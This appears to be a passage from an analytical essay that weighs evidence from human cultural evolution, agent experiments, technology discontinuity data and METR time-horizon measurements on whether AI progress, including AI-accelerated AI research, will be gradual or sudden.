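Pope's arithmetic predicts too much cultural growth in chimpanzees. If a chimpanzee passed on just one ten-millionth of what it learned, the same calculation would have chimpanzee culture advancing about a hundred times as fast as chimpanzee genes. Yet chimpanzee traditions have hardly accumulated. Growth also depends on whether later learners add to what they inherit, which a count of brain updates doesn't measure.

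It is also odd that our ancestors went so long without the large benefit of culture. Passing on what they learn is so useful to animals that many species have evolved ways to do it, and our ancestors may already have been able to pass on plenty. They may have lacked something worth passing on, such as a first practice that spread easily and led to others. In that case, the jump began with a discovery, which can happen suddenly. AI agents can exchange any amount of text, but nobody knows whether they too lack a practice that would set off growth.

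Pope concludes from his account that forecasters should not use human evolution as evidence about the pace of AI at all. He compares evolution to a company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers have nothing to learn from that company. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that if civilisation had taken millions of years of steady gains to develop, people would surely have taken that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI. It argues that civilisation's rapid development must therefore be at least slight evidence against gradual progress.

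This objection is right for anyone who isn't certain both that Pope's mechanism explains the whole human jump and that AI has no equivalent. They have to give the human case some weight, within the same kind of limit as for Christiano's story.

The *Response* also argues that the two routes Pope leaves open closely resemble the one he rules out. An AI system that does AI research is like people working out how to teach other people, and one that prepares its own training data is like parents preparing lessons for their children. If the comparison holds, Pope has shown only that AI has not yet been through a jump like the human one, not that it can't. His best defence is about scale, because he sees no hidden factor of a billion that developers could release.

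### Whether the gain from sharing is already spent

Ten years before Pope's post, Yudkowsky considered whether sharing knowledge was a one-time gain. Humans greatly outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. The more the Moon landings were due to population size and writing, the less they were due to better brains.

Yudkowsky then argues both sides. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably not understand linear algebra even in a million years, so communication isn't enough without the right kind of mind. On the other hand, no single brain discovered electricity and put it to use. Speech and writing let thinking accumulate across populations and centuries. If nothing else of that kind remains to be invented, AI can't repeat the gain.

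Humans may be only just past the threshold for cultural learning. People can't transfer a complete skill from one head to another, or make thousands of copies of Einstein who share their thoughts, but AI systems might do both. Humans could then have achieved only 1% of the sharing that is possible, leaving the other 99% open to AI. However, the first 1% may have brought most of the benefit.

To illustrate this reply, Yudkowsky imagines a hundred million individuals whose success depends on how much thinking the best-informed of them can draw on. He gives no formula, but a simple one reproduces his conclusions. Let *s* be the share of everyone else's thinking that reaches that individual. In a population of *n*, that individual can draw on 1 + *s*(*n* − 1) lifetimes of thinking, including their own.

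| Population | Share of work passed on | Lifetimes of thinking available |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| 100 million | 99% | 99 million |
| 1,000 | 1% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

If a hundred million individuals go from sharing none of their thinking to sharing 1% of it, the thinking available to each of them grows about a million times. Going from 1% to 99% multiplies it by only 99. Individuals in a group of a thousand that shares 1% therefore have more to draw on than individuals in a group of a hundred million that shares nothing. But a thousand who share everything have far less to draw on than a hundred million who share 1%, so a small group of AI systems that communicate perfectly might not outdo humanity.

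The value of the last step, from 1% to 99%, depends on how achievement grows with accumulated thinking. If each tenfold increase in thinking brings the same gain, the step from 0% to 1% brings six such gains and the last step brings two. If achievement grows in direct proportion to thinking, the last step brings 98 times as much as the first, because it adds 98 million lifetimes instead of one million. Even on the first assumption, AI could gain a third as much as separates isolated animals from a civilisation, which would be enormous.

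The row with no sharing doesn't describe real apes, either. If they share one part in a million, the best-informed ape has about 100 lifetimes to draw on, and increasing sharing to 1% multiplies that by 10,000 instead of a million. Yudkowsky notes more generally that any noise or inefficiency would blur the conclusion.

He also replies that if speech and writing had used up most of the gain, it is hard to see why printing, and later the industrial revolution, seem to have brought even more. Printing's effect is hard to isolate, because about three centuries separate Gutenberg's press from the first factories, and much else changed in that time. But it is some evidence that a better way of sharing knowledge can still bring large gains long after the first one.

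Yudkowsky concludes that all gains are in a sense one-time, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that there is no reason for the supply of such gains to end with us. He readily accepts that our ancestors crossed thresholds. But he doubts that a species as young as ours is already 99% of the way over one, rather than 10% or 0.03%, and he is extremely sceptical that every big threshold is behind us. That is a sensible guess about whether large gains remain, but it gives no reason to think that AI will make them suddenly.

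### What AI agents forget

Pope compared evolution with the training of AI models, but what happens to a model after training looks more like his description of animals. When an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs) learns something while working, the new knowledge is held in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) points out that this space is expensive, that models use long inputs unevenly and that the contents are lost when the session ends. According to the same paper, none of the places where agents now store what they learn lets knowledge build up both across agents and across generations.

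In 2023 Steven Byrnes, whom the *Response* cites, made the related criticism that language models could not learn autonomously, as people do and as AlphaZero did when it mastered board games by playing against itself. People have had much the same brains for 100,000 years and went from stone tools to nuclear reactors without anyone outside the species teaching them. Language models have improved because people kept giving them more data, more computing power and better training.

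AI is already far ahead of people in one respect, because developers can copy a whole model exactly, with everything it learned in training. In the arithmetic of copying, this is a transmission fidelity of 1, at which a chain of copies never ends. But a skill that one running copy picks up can reach the others only through text or further training, and both can lose part of it.

### How much survives a handover

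*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured the loss when agents pass on knowledge as text, using 56 small worlds with hidden rules. In one world, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out that the lamps show how to set the dials. An agent plays one "life" at a time, and each ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks a rule that stops everything. Its score is the number of marks it reaches, from 0 to 5. The layout changes from life to life but the rules don't, so only knowledge of the rules is worth passing on.

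Liu compared a chain of eight agents with a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything. Each agent in the chain played one life and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. That was enough room for a useful note, since every model scored at least 4.6 when given notes of that length written by the worlds' designer. All six models still learned less in the chain. For most, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did after four lives.

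Further versions of the chain showed where the knowledge went. These are the average scores of one of the two strongest models, gpt-6.1-sol, over the last four lives, in the ten worlds where it lost the most:

| What each agent starts with | Score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length written from the full record of all lives | 3.47 |
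| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier lives | 4.24 |

A new agent that read the full record did as well as the agent that had lived through it. No human student can take over a teacher's experience so completely. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. An agent that has seen only one life leaves out observations whose importance becomes clear only after several, so the next agent can't compare them with its own. Asking for more careful notes hardly helped.

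The notes preserved conclusions well. When one of gpt-6.1-sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next did too in 89% of cases, but when a rule was missing, it appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. High fidelity alone therefore did not produce much accumulation, and in the models of human culture, creativity alone does not either.

These agents may be worse than people at passing on what they learn. In an earlier human experiment whose design Liu followed, chains of players who left each other messages about unfamiliar video games learned about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. But those players didn't face a new layout each time, and many of Liu's worlds take several lives to work out. The loss also shifts to harder worlds as models improve. Stronger models lost almost nothing in worlds they could solve within two lives, and lost most in worlds at the edge of their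 ability, where new knowledge is most valuable.

### Cultures among agents

Other experiments have tested whether groups of agents can develop something like a culture. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026), groups of three agents remembered nothing from one turn to the next but shared a store of text that steadily decayed. They began to cooperate without instructions, found ways to manage the store, and kept rewriting texts that would otherwise have disappeared. *GlossoGen* (2026) describes agents that invented languages and passed some of them on to new agents, including agents that could not have built those languages alone. The bumblebees and the Zambian chimpanzees likewise learned skills they had failed to invent.

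Preserving a text or learning a ready-made language shows that a tradition can last, but not that each generation can do more than the one before. *TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer, since its agents extended one another's creations into long lineages and set up institutions to govern themselves. They did so only when pressure from their surroundings, limits on their own thinking and lasting shared objects reinforced one another. Under other conditions, the societies collapsed or stopped developing. Greater scale, intelligence or creativity alone was not enough, which fits the idea that human culture needed several conditions at once.

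*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) provides evidence that sharing can improve the models themselves. Four small models learned mathematics and science together. Each model proposed solutions, and a solution entered the shared memory only if all the other models judged it correct. Once 1,024 solutions had passed, the models trained on them, gaining lasting skill from the shared text. Average test scores rose by between 8.8 and 18.9 points, depending on the model.

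Much of that gain did not require a society, since the best methods for a model learning alone came within 2.9 to 6.5 points of the group's results. Sharing unchecked work lowered the four models' average from 41.5 before the experiment to 37.8 at the end, while sharing checked work raised it to 54.8. Mathematics suits checking unusually well, because a wrong solution is often easy to spot.

### Teams of a thousand

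Large teams of agents have achieved the most on tasks where a computer can check the work. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in a 129-page paper in 1995. The new proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that one researcher and dozens of agents wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days.

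Early attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the AI agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on and shows which ones still need a proof. This looks like a cultural unlock for AI, since the agents succeeded once they had a better way to share knowledge. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the failed attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding routine code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that such AI-written proofs were now robust enough for others to build on.

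In November, a team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 did the same in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. They did not have Prove2Me, and no researcher directed them. They generated a third as much text, and their proof was a seventh as long. Anthropic gave them a shared database, 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the September proof, and told one agent to lead the other 999.

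iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the agents organised themselves. Within ten minutes the leader had set up five tables in the database for assigning tasks, sharing notes and recording finished work. It later postponed 47 statements that its helpers found too hard, moved nearly everyone to ten easier ones, and then returned to the rest. The last obstacle was a theorem that one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. About 750 helpers divided it into 2,418 smaller tasks, up to ten levels deep, and proved it after 28.4 hours.

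Axiom Math, a start-up, used a similar approach on the Stacks Project, a reference work to which mathematicians have contributed since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's agents turned some 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. The agents found their own tasks and worked on them in parallel, within a loose hierarchy that the company imposed. Each result in the Stacks Project builds on others, so the agents had to keep millions of lines consistent.

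These teams share far more of their work than people do, well beyond the 1% in Yudkowsky's example, because any agent can read exactly what any other has recorded. They made large gains in speed and scale on work that people had already outlined, but this is much less than a second human jump. It is also hard to tell how much of the November improvement came from inheriting the September results, because the November team was much larger and used a newer model. The progress accumulated in the code, so unless developers train a new model on it, the next team will have to read what the last one learned.

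### Other missing pieces

In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, but they reply that AI may lack some other ability that humans always had. Our ancestors always had long-term memory and could always learn from experience, so neither could have been the last ability they needed, but either could be the last one AI needs. They say there could be a dozen such candidates, and the first company to find the right one might pull ahead of its competitors the way humans pulled ahead of other animals.

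The reply is difficult to refute because there are a dozen candidates and no way to tell which matters. The part about memory is easier to test, and Liu's experiment is a modest test of it. Across all 56 worlds, gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.96 with no information from earlier lives, 3.77 with a chain of short notes and 4.41 with complete memory. Memory helped a great deal, but the notes, a crude substitute for complete memory, provided about three-quarters of the benefit. If other work is similar, better memory will bring steady gains as developers improve on the notes and records that agents use now. However, eight lives in a toy world are a poor guide to years of experience in a job, where an agent could build up far more knowledge.

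The slow start of human culture also doesn't mean that a culture of AI agents would start slowly. In the toy model of accumulating skills, the group just above the tipping point needed 200 generations to build up almost ten times as many skills as the group just below it. For people, 200 generations is about 5,000 years. If each team of agents inherited the work of the last and took 29 hours, as the November team did, 200 generations would take eight months. That pace is realistic only where a computer can check the results, because drug trials and harvests would still take as long as they do now.

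## Whether AI progress is smooth or sudden

Human prehistory is indirect evidence about AI. Researchers now have several years of measurements of AI itself and records of how often other technologies have improved in jumps.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends, from the size of ships to the temperatures at which superconductors work. It compares each new record with what the earlier trend predicted. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand out.

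Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust. Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per weight of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but they brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Many famous inventions produced no jump. Penicillin did not bring even ten years' worth of sudden progress in reducing US deaths from syphilis, and AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the deep-learning boom, did not bring that much in reducing image-recognition errors.

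About 32% of the trends had a large, robust discontinuity at some point in their history. But only 1.4% of new data points were discontinuities of this kind, and an average trend had about one chance in a thousand of one in any given year. The first base rate is relevant to whether AI progress will ever jump, the second to whether the next model will be a jump, and the third to whether next year will bring one.

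These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the investigators picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. In the discussion of *a prior for technological discontinuities*, one investigator considered a figure of 42%, based on another person's list of promising cases, but pointed out that a category such as robotics contains many technologies, not all of which jumped, which would make the true rate substantially lower.

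Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the trend line used for comparison. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate itself rises. If AI speeds up its own development, progress that follows a hyperbolic trend may look like a jump to people who expected exponential growth.

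### Emergent abilities

Language models soon seemed to offer examples of sudden progress. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and scores rose sharply once models reached that size.

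Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Many tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will get a five-digit answer right only 3% of the time, but that rises to 33% at 80% accuracy per digit and 77% at 95%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, GPT-3's progress in arithmetic looked smooth. They also created apparent jumps in image models by changing only the scoring.

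This is a good reason not to infer a new mechanism from a sudden rise in a score. The rise can still matter, because an accountant needs the whole sum to be right. Scoring also doesn't explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

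The same dispute returned in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview showed a sudden jump over earlier models in writing exploits. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus cites a chart that puts Mythos close to the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A model can evidently improve sharply at one skill while its average across many skills stays near the trend.

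In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) doubts that anyone can say how big steps in AI progress are. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but no measure of AI ability has units like that. Progress that looks smooth on one scale can look sudden on another, and nobody knows which scale is right. A practical alternative is to ask about particular effects, such as whether a model can do a certain job.

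### What Google DeepMind assumes

Google DeepMind's safety plan depends partly on AI progress being smooth. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will not jump by a large amount as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. If AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they think developers would very likely fail to foresee some major problem. They say AI progress has not looked that discontinuous, so developers can test safety methods on each generation of models and leave the problems of much more powerful systems for later.

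The assumption does not limit how much ability can rise in a month. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will automate research, which would produce more and better AI systems, which would automate more research. The inputs would then grow very quickly. Developers would still pass through every intermediate level of ability, but they might have very little time at each one, so Shah and colleagues expect that AI may have to do more of the safety work.

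They also allow for thresholds in effects. A developer can decide in advance how capable a model would have to be to help someone cause serious harm, tie that level to a test score, forecast when models will reach it, and have protections ready by then. This is sensible when people know which ability to watch, but it protects less against the kind of threshold Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, where nobody knows which missing ability matters.

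### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and recording how long they take. It then runs each model six times on each task, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

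Leading models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold every year.

Progress was slower before 2024. In January, METR (2026) had revised its set of tasks and recalculated the trend:

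| Period | Doubling time on original tasks (days) | Doubling time on revised tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Both columns show acceleration, but the amount depends on the tasks. After the revision, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than January's 89 days. The tasks had changed again, so this doesn't prove a slowdown, but it isn't evidence that the doubling time was still shrinking.

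People who watched for a sudden change in the pace of AI progress have mostly not found one. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the tenfold yearly growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up much of developers' computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. As of November, growth was still about tenfold a year.

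### What the horizon leaves out

METR's figures are least certain for the longest tasks. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated how long the rest would take people. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) discusses an estimate with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours and warns that some of the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

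The tasks are also tidier than most work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that a computer can score all of them, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that few penalise mistakes. METR acknowledges such limits, and its newer tests include work that calls for judgement, on which models do worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

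Success half the time is a low standard for most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses company data to calculate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time on real research work. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

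Much of that difference is because METR's testers see each task for the first time, while a company's own researchers know their code and might do the same task in a tenth of the time. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. So the 27 hours doesn't represent a day or more of an experienced employee's work, but if the exaggeration is constant, it doesn't affect the rate of growth.

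### Signs of acceleration

Public models give an incomplete picture of AI progress because companies use their newest models internally before release. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

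The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which shows progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier pace. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single step up at Mythos with no other change in pace. That reading is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

But the estimate is fragile. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors,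 and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Even if the pace did double, that is a steeper trend, not a jump. After a year at double the pace, a measure is one year ahead of its old trend, and several models contributed to that lead. AI Impacts, by contrast, looked for single advances equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate.

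### Crossing the human range

Another measure of suddenness is how long AI takes to go from the level of a weak human performer to that of the best. Yudkowsky has long expected this to be quick. In a 2008 essay he drew a scale on which a village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side, with a chimpanzee some way below them and a mouse further down. He reasoned that all people have the same basic brain design, so the differences between them are tiny compared with their distance from a chimpanzee. An AI system that climbed this scale would seem unimpressive for a long time and then pass everyone almost at once.

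Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues gathered data that suggest AI often moves through the range of human ability gradually rather than suddenly. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to beating the best humans, draughts programs 38 years, and Go programs more than 30. Progress was quickest in image recognition, where AI went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in about three years.

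Language models have improved much faster at mathematics than chess programs did at chess, going from the level of a struggling schoolchild to that of a leading mathematician in about five years. In 2021, a system built on GPT-3 solved just over half of a set of school word problems. Less than four years later, models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in November 2026 Claude helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis.

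Five years is far shorter than in Grace's board-game cases but far longer than the near-instant crossing of the human range that Yudkowsky's picture suggests. People could examine several generations of models in that time. Yudkowsky's picture also depends on individual humans being far more intelligent than individual chimpanzees. If culture accounts for most of the gap, the distance from chimpanzee to village idiot shrinks, and the human range takes up more of the scale.

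### Long tasks

Smooth progress can still have sudden effects. The simplest reason is that long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, it finishes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. It therefore has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps at 99% reliability per step, 138 steps at 99.5%, and 693 steps at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can finish with even odds, so going from 99% to 99.5% is a large improvement even though the two figures look almost the same.

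This probably explains part of the growth in time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. Fixing half of its errors helps an agent as much as making half as many.

Someone who needs one particular job done may experience the same trend as a fairly abrupt change. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and errors are equally likely at every point in a task, success on a job that takes a person eight hours changes as follows:

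| Months from start | Time horizon (hours) | Success on the eight-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 3.6 | 2 | 6% |
| 7.2 | 4 | 25% |
| 10.8 | 8 | 50% |
| 14.4 | 16 | 71% |
| 18 | 32 | 84% |

In a year and a half, the system goes from useless for this job to fairly dependable, though the underlying trend stays smooth. A business that tried it in the first month and gave up might be surprised a year later by how much it had improved.

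Real errors are spread less evenly across tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks METR gave it near its time horizon, and always failed on another third. Some tasks require something a model can't do, and becoming more reliable at other things won't help it complete them.

### Missing pieces

A job may have several parts that are of little use separately. An automated laboratory that can plan experiments, run them and analyse the results, but can't tell when a result is wrong, may produce nothing anyone can trust. Better planning then adds little, but the laboratory becomes useful once it can detect errors. Its useful output could therefore rise abruptly even if every part improved steadily.

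AI Impacts considers a similar argument, that uneven skills could make progress sudden. By the time self-driving cars can handle every situation, they might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists could suddenly become much safer when the cars replace human drivers. AI Impacts replies, much as Ngo did, that people can do the parts of a task that a machine can't, so the benefits arrive earlier and more gradually.

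The human contribution then becomes the bottleneck. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a reader gives a simple case. If half of a team's time goes on work other than coding, and the two kinds of work can't substitute for each other, then faster coding can at most double the team's output. More generally, if AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. With an invented value of 100 for *s*, the speed-up is:

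| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

If AI takes over a steadily growing share of some kind of work, most of the effect comes at the end. Automating the first 90% of a job makes it nine times as fast, and automating the last 10% makes it eleven times faster again. But the earlier gains are also large, so the change would hardly come without warning.

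### Chain reactions

The third mechanism is feedback, in which an improvement causes further improvement. Yudkowsky's favourite illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The feedback factor, *k*, is the average number of further splits each split causes. As the team slowly pulled out a control rod, *k* rose smoothly past 1. It reached only 1.0006, but that was enough for the reaction to keep doubling every couple of minutes until Fermi shut it down.

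As with the chain of learners, one initial unit leads to 1/(1 − *k*) units in total when *k* is below 1. When *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Two processes on either side of the line give these totals:

| Feedback factor | Total after 1,000 rounds | Total after 10,000 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 630 | 1,000 | Dies out |
| 1.001 | 1,700 | 22 million | Grows without limit |

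The threshold is sharp, yet the two processes stay within a factor of three of each other for a thousand rounds, much like the groups on either side of the tipping point in the toy model of culture. How sudden the growth seems depends on how long each round takes. In Fermi's reactor, fewer than 1% of the neutrons were released after a delay of seconds or more, but these slowed the reaction's growth enough for people to control it.

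### AI that does AI research

The most important feedback loop for AI is between AI systems and the research that improves them. Suppose researchers without AI would improve their models by one unit in a year. The better models help with research, which adds *k* units of improvement. That improvement leads to *k*² more, and so on.

METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic came from AI, which allows a rough estimate of *k*, the amount of further progress that each unit of progress causes. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the 2 units, so *k* would be 0.8/2, or 0.4. If the pace had tripled and AI were responsible for all of the increase, *k* would be 2/3. Both values are well below 1.

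That is less reassuring than it looks, because *k* was presumably close to zero a few years ago and should rise as AI takes over more of the work. The total speed-up from feedback is 1.7 times at a *k* of 0.4, five times at 0.8, and ten times at 0.9. The calculation also assumes that each gain has already had its full effect. If *k* is above 1, progress would still reach twice the old pace before accelerating further, so a single measurement can't establish whether *k* is above or below 1. A series of measurements could, because the speed-up would level off if *k* were constant and below 1.

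OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If errors are equally likely at every point in a task, both rises imply that the length of task agents complete half the time grew by a factor of about 1.9 in seven months. It would then double roughly every seven and a half months, about half the pace that METR found on its benchmark. The true pace may be higher, since researchers probably give agents harder kinds of work as the agents improve.

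Success also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, and that more research activity doesn't establish that science is moving faster. OpenAI asked researchers what share of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If they were right about the trade, the agents made each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. But this is an opinion about value, and Anthropic's staff have given far higher figures in informal polls, which METR regarded as very weak evidence.

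Choosing which experiments to run is plausibly a missing skill, since faster coding helps little if researchers test the wrong ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill directly on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

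Eight tasks can't establish that this result carries over to real laboratories, but if it does, one of the main reasons to expect *k* to stay low is getting weaker. But METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. AI may be better at planning experiments to improve a measurable result than projects whose value only an expert can judge. Research needs both, and in the speed-up formula, even a small share of work that AI can't do limits the overall speed-up.

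Ideas may also become harder to find, and experiments need limited computing power. METR saw no evidence that either would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. AI Impacts observes that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast or far enough to dominate everything else. That is a good reason for initial scepticism, but it is a weaker reason now that there are measurements of this particular loop.

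It may be hard to tell when a company's models pass a threshold, even one the company set itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### A threshold without chimpanzees

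Whether *k* will pass 1 has little to do with why humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees. People have used their intelligence to improve tools, crops and schools but have barely improved the brain, so human history contains no example of this loop at full strength. AI research could still push *k* above 1 even if culture explains the whole gap between the species, and if humans have a special form of reasoning and AI acquires it, slow experiments or scarce computing power could still keep *k* below 1.

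A few companies hold the evidence that would settle the question. After METR's assessment, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra said that some of the data "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She also agreed with a sceptic that the public debate urgently needs more and better evidence. If each company regularly published figures on how much of its progress depends on its own models, people could see whether the speed-up is levelling off.
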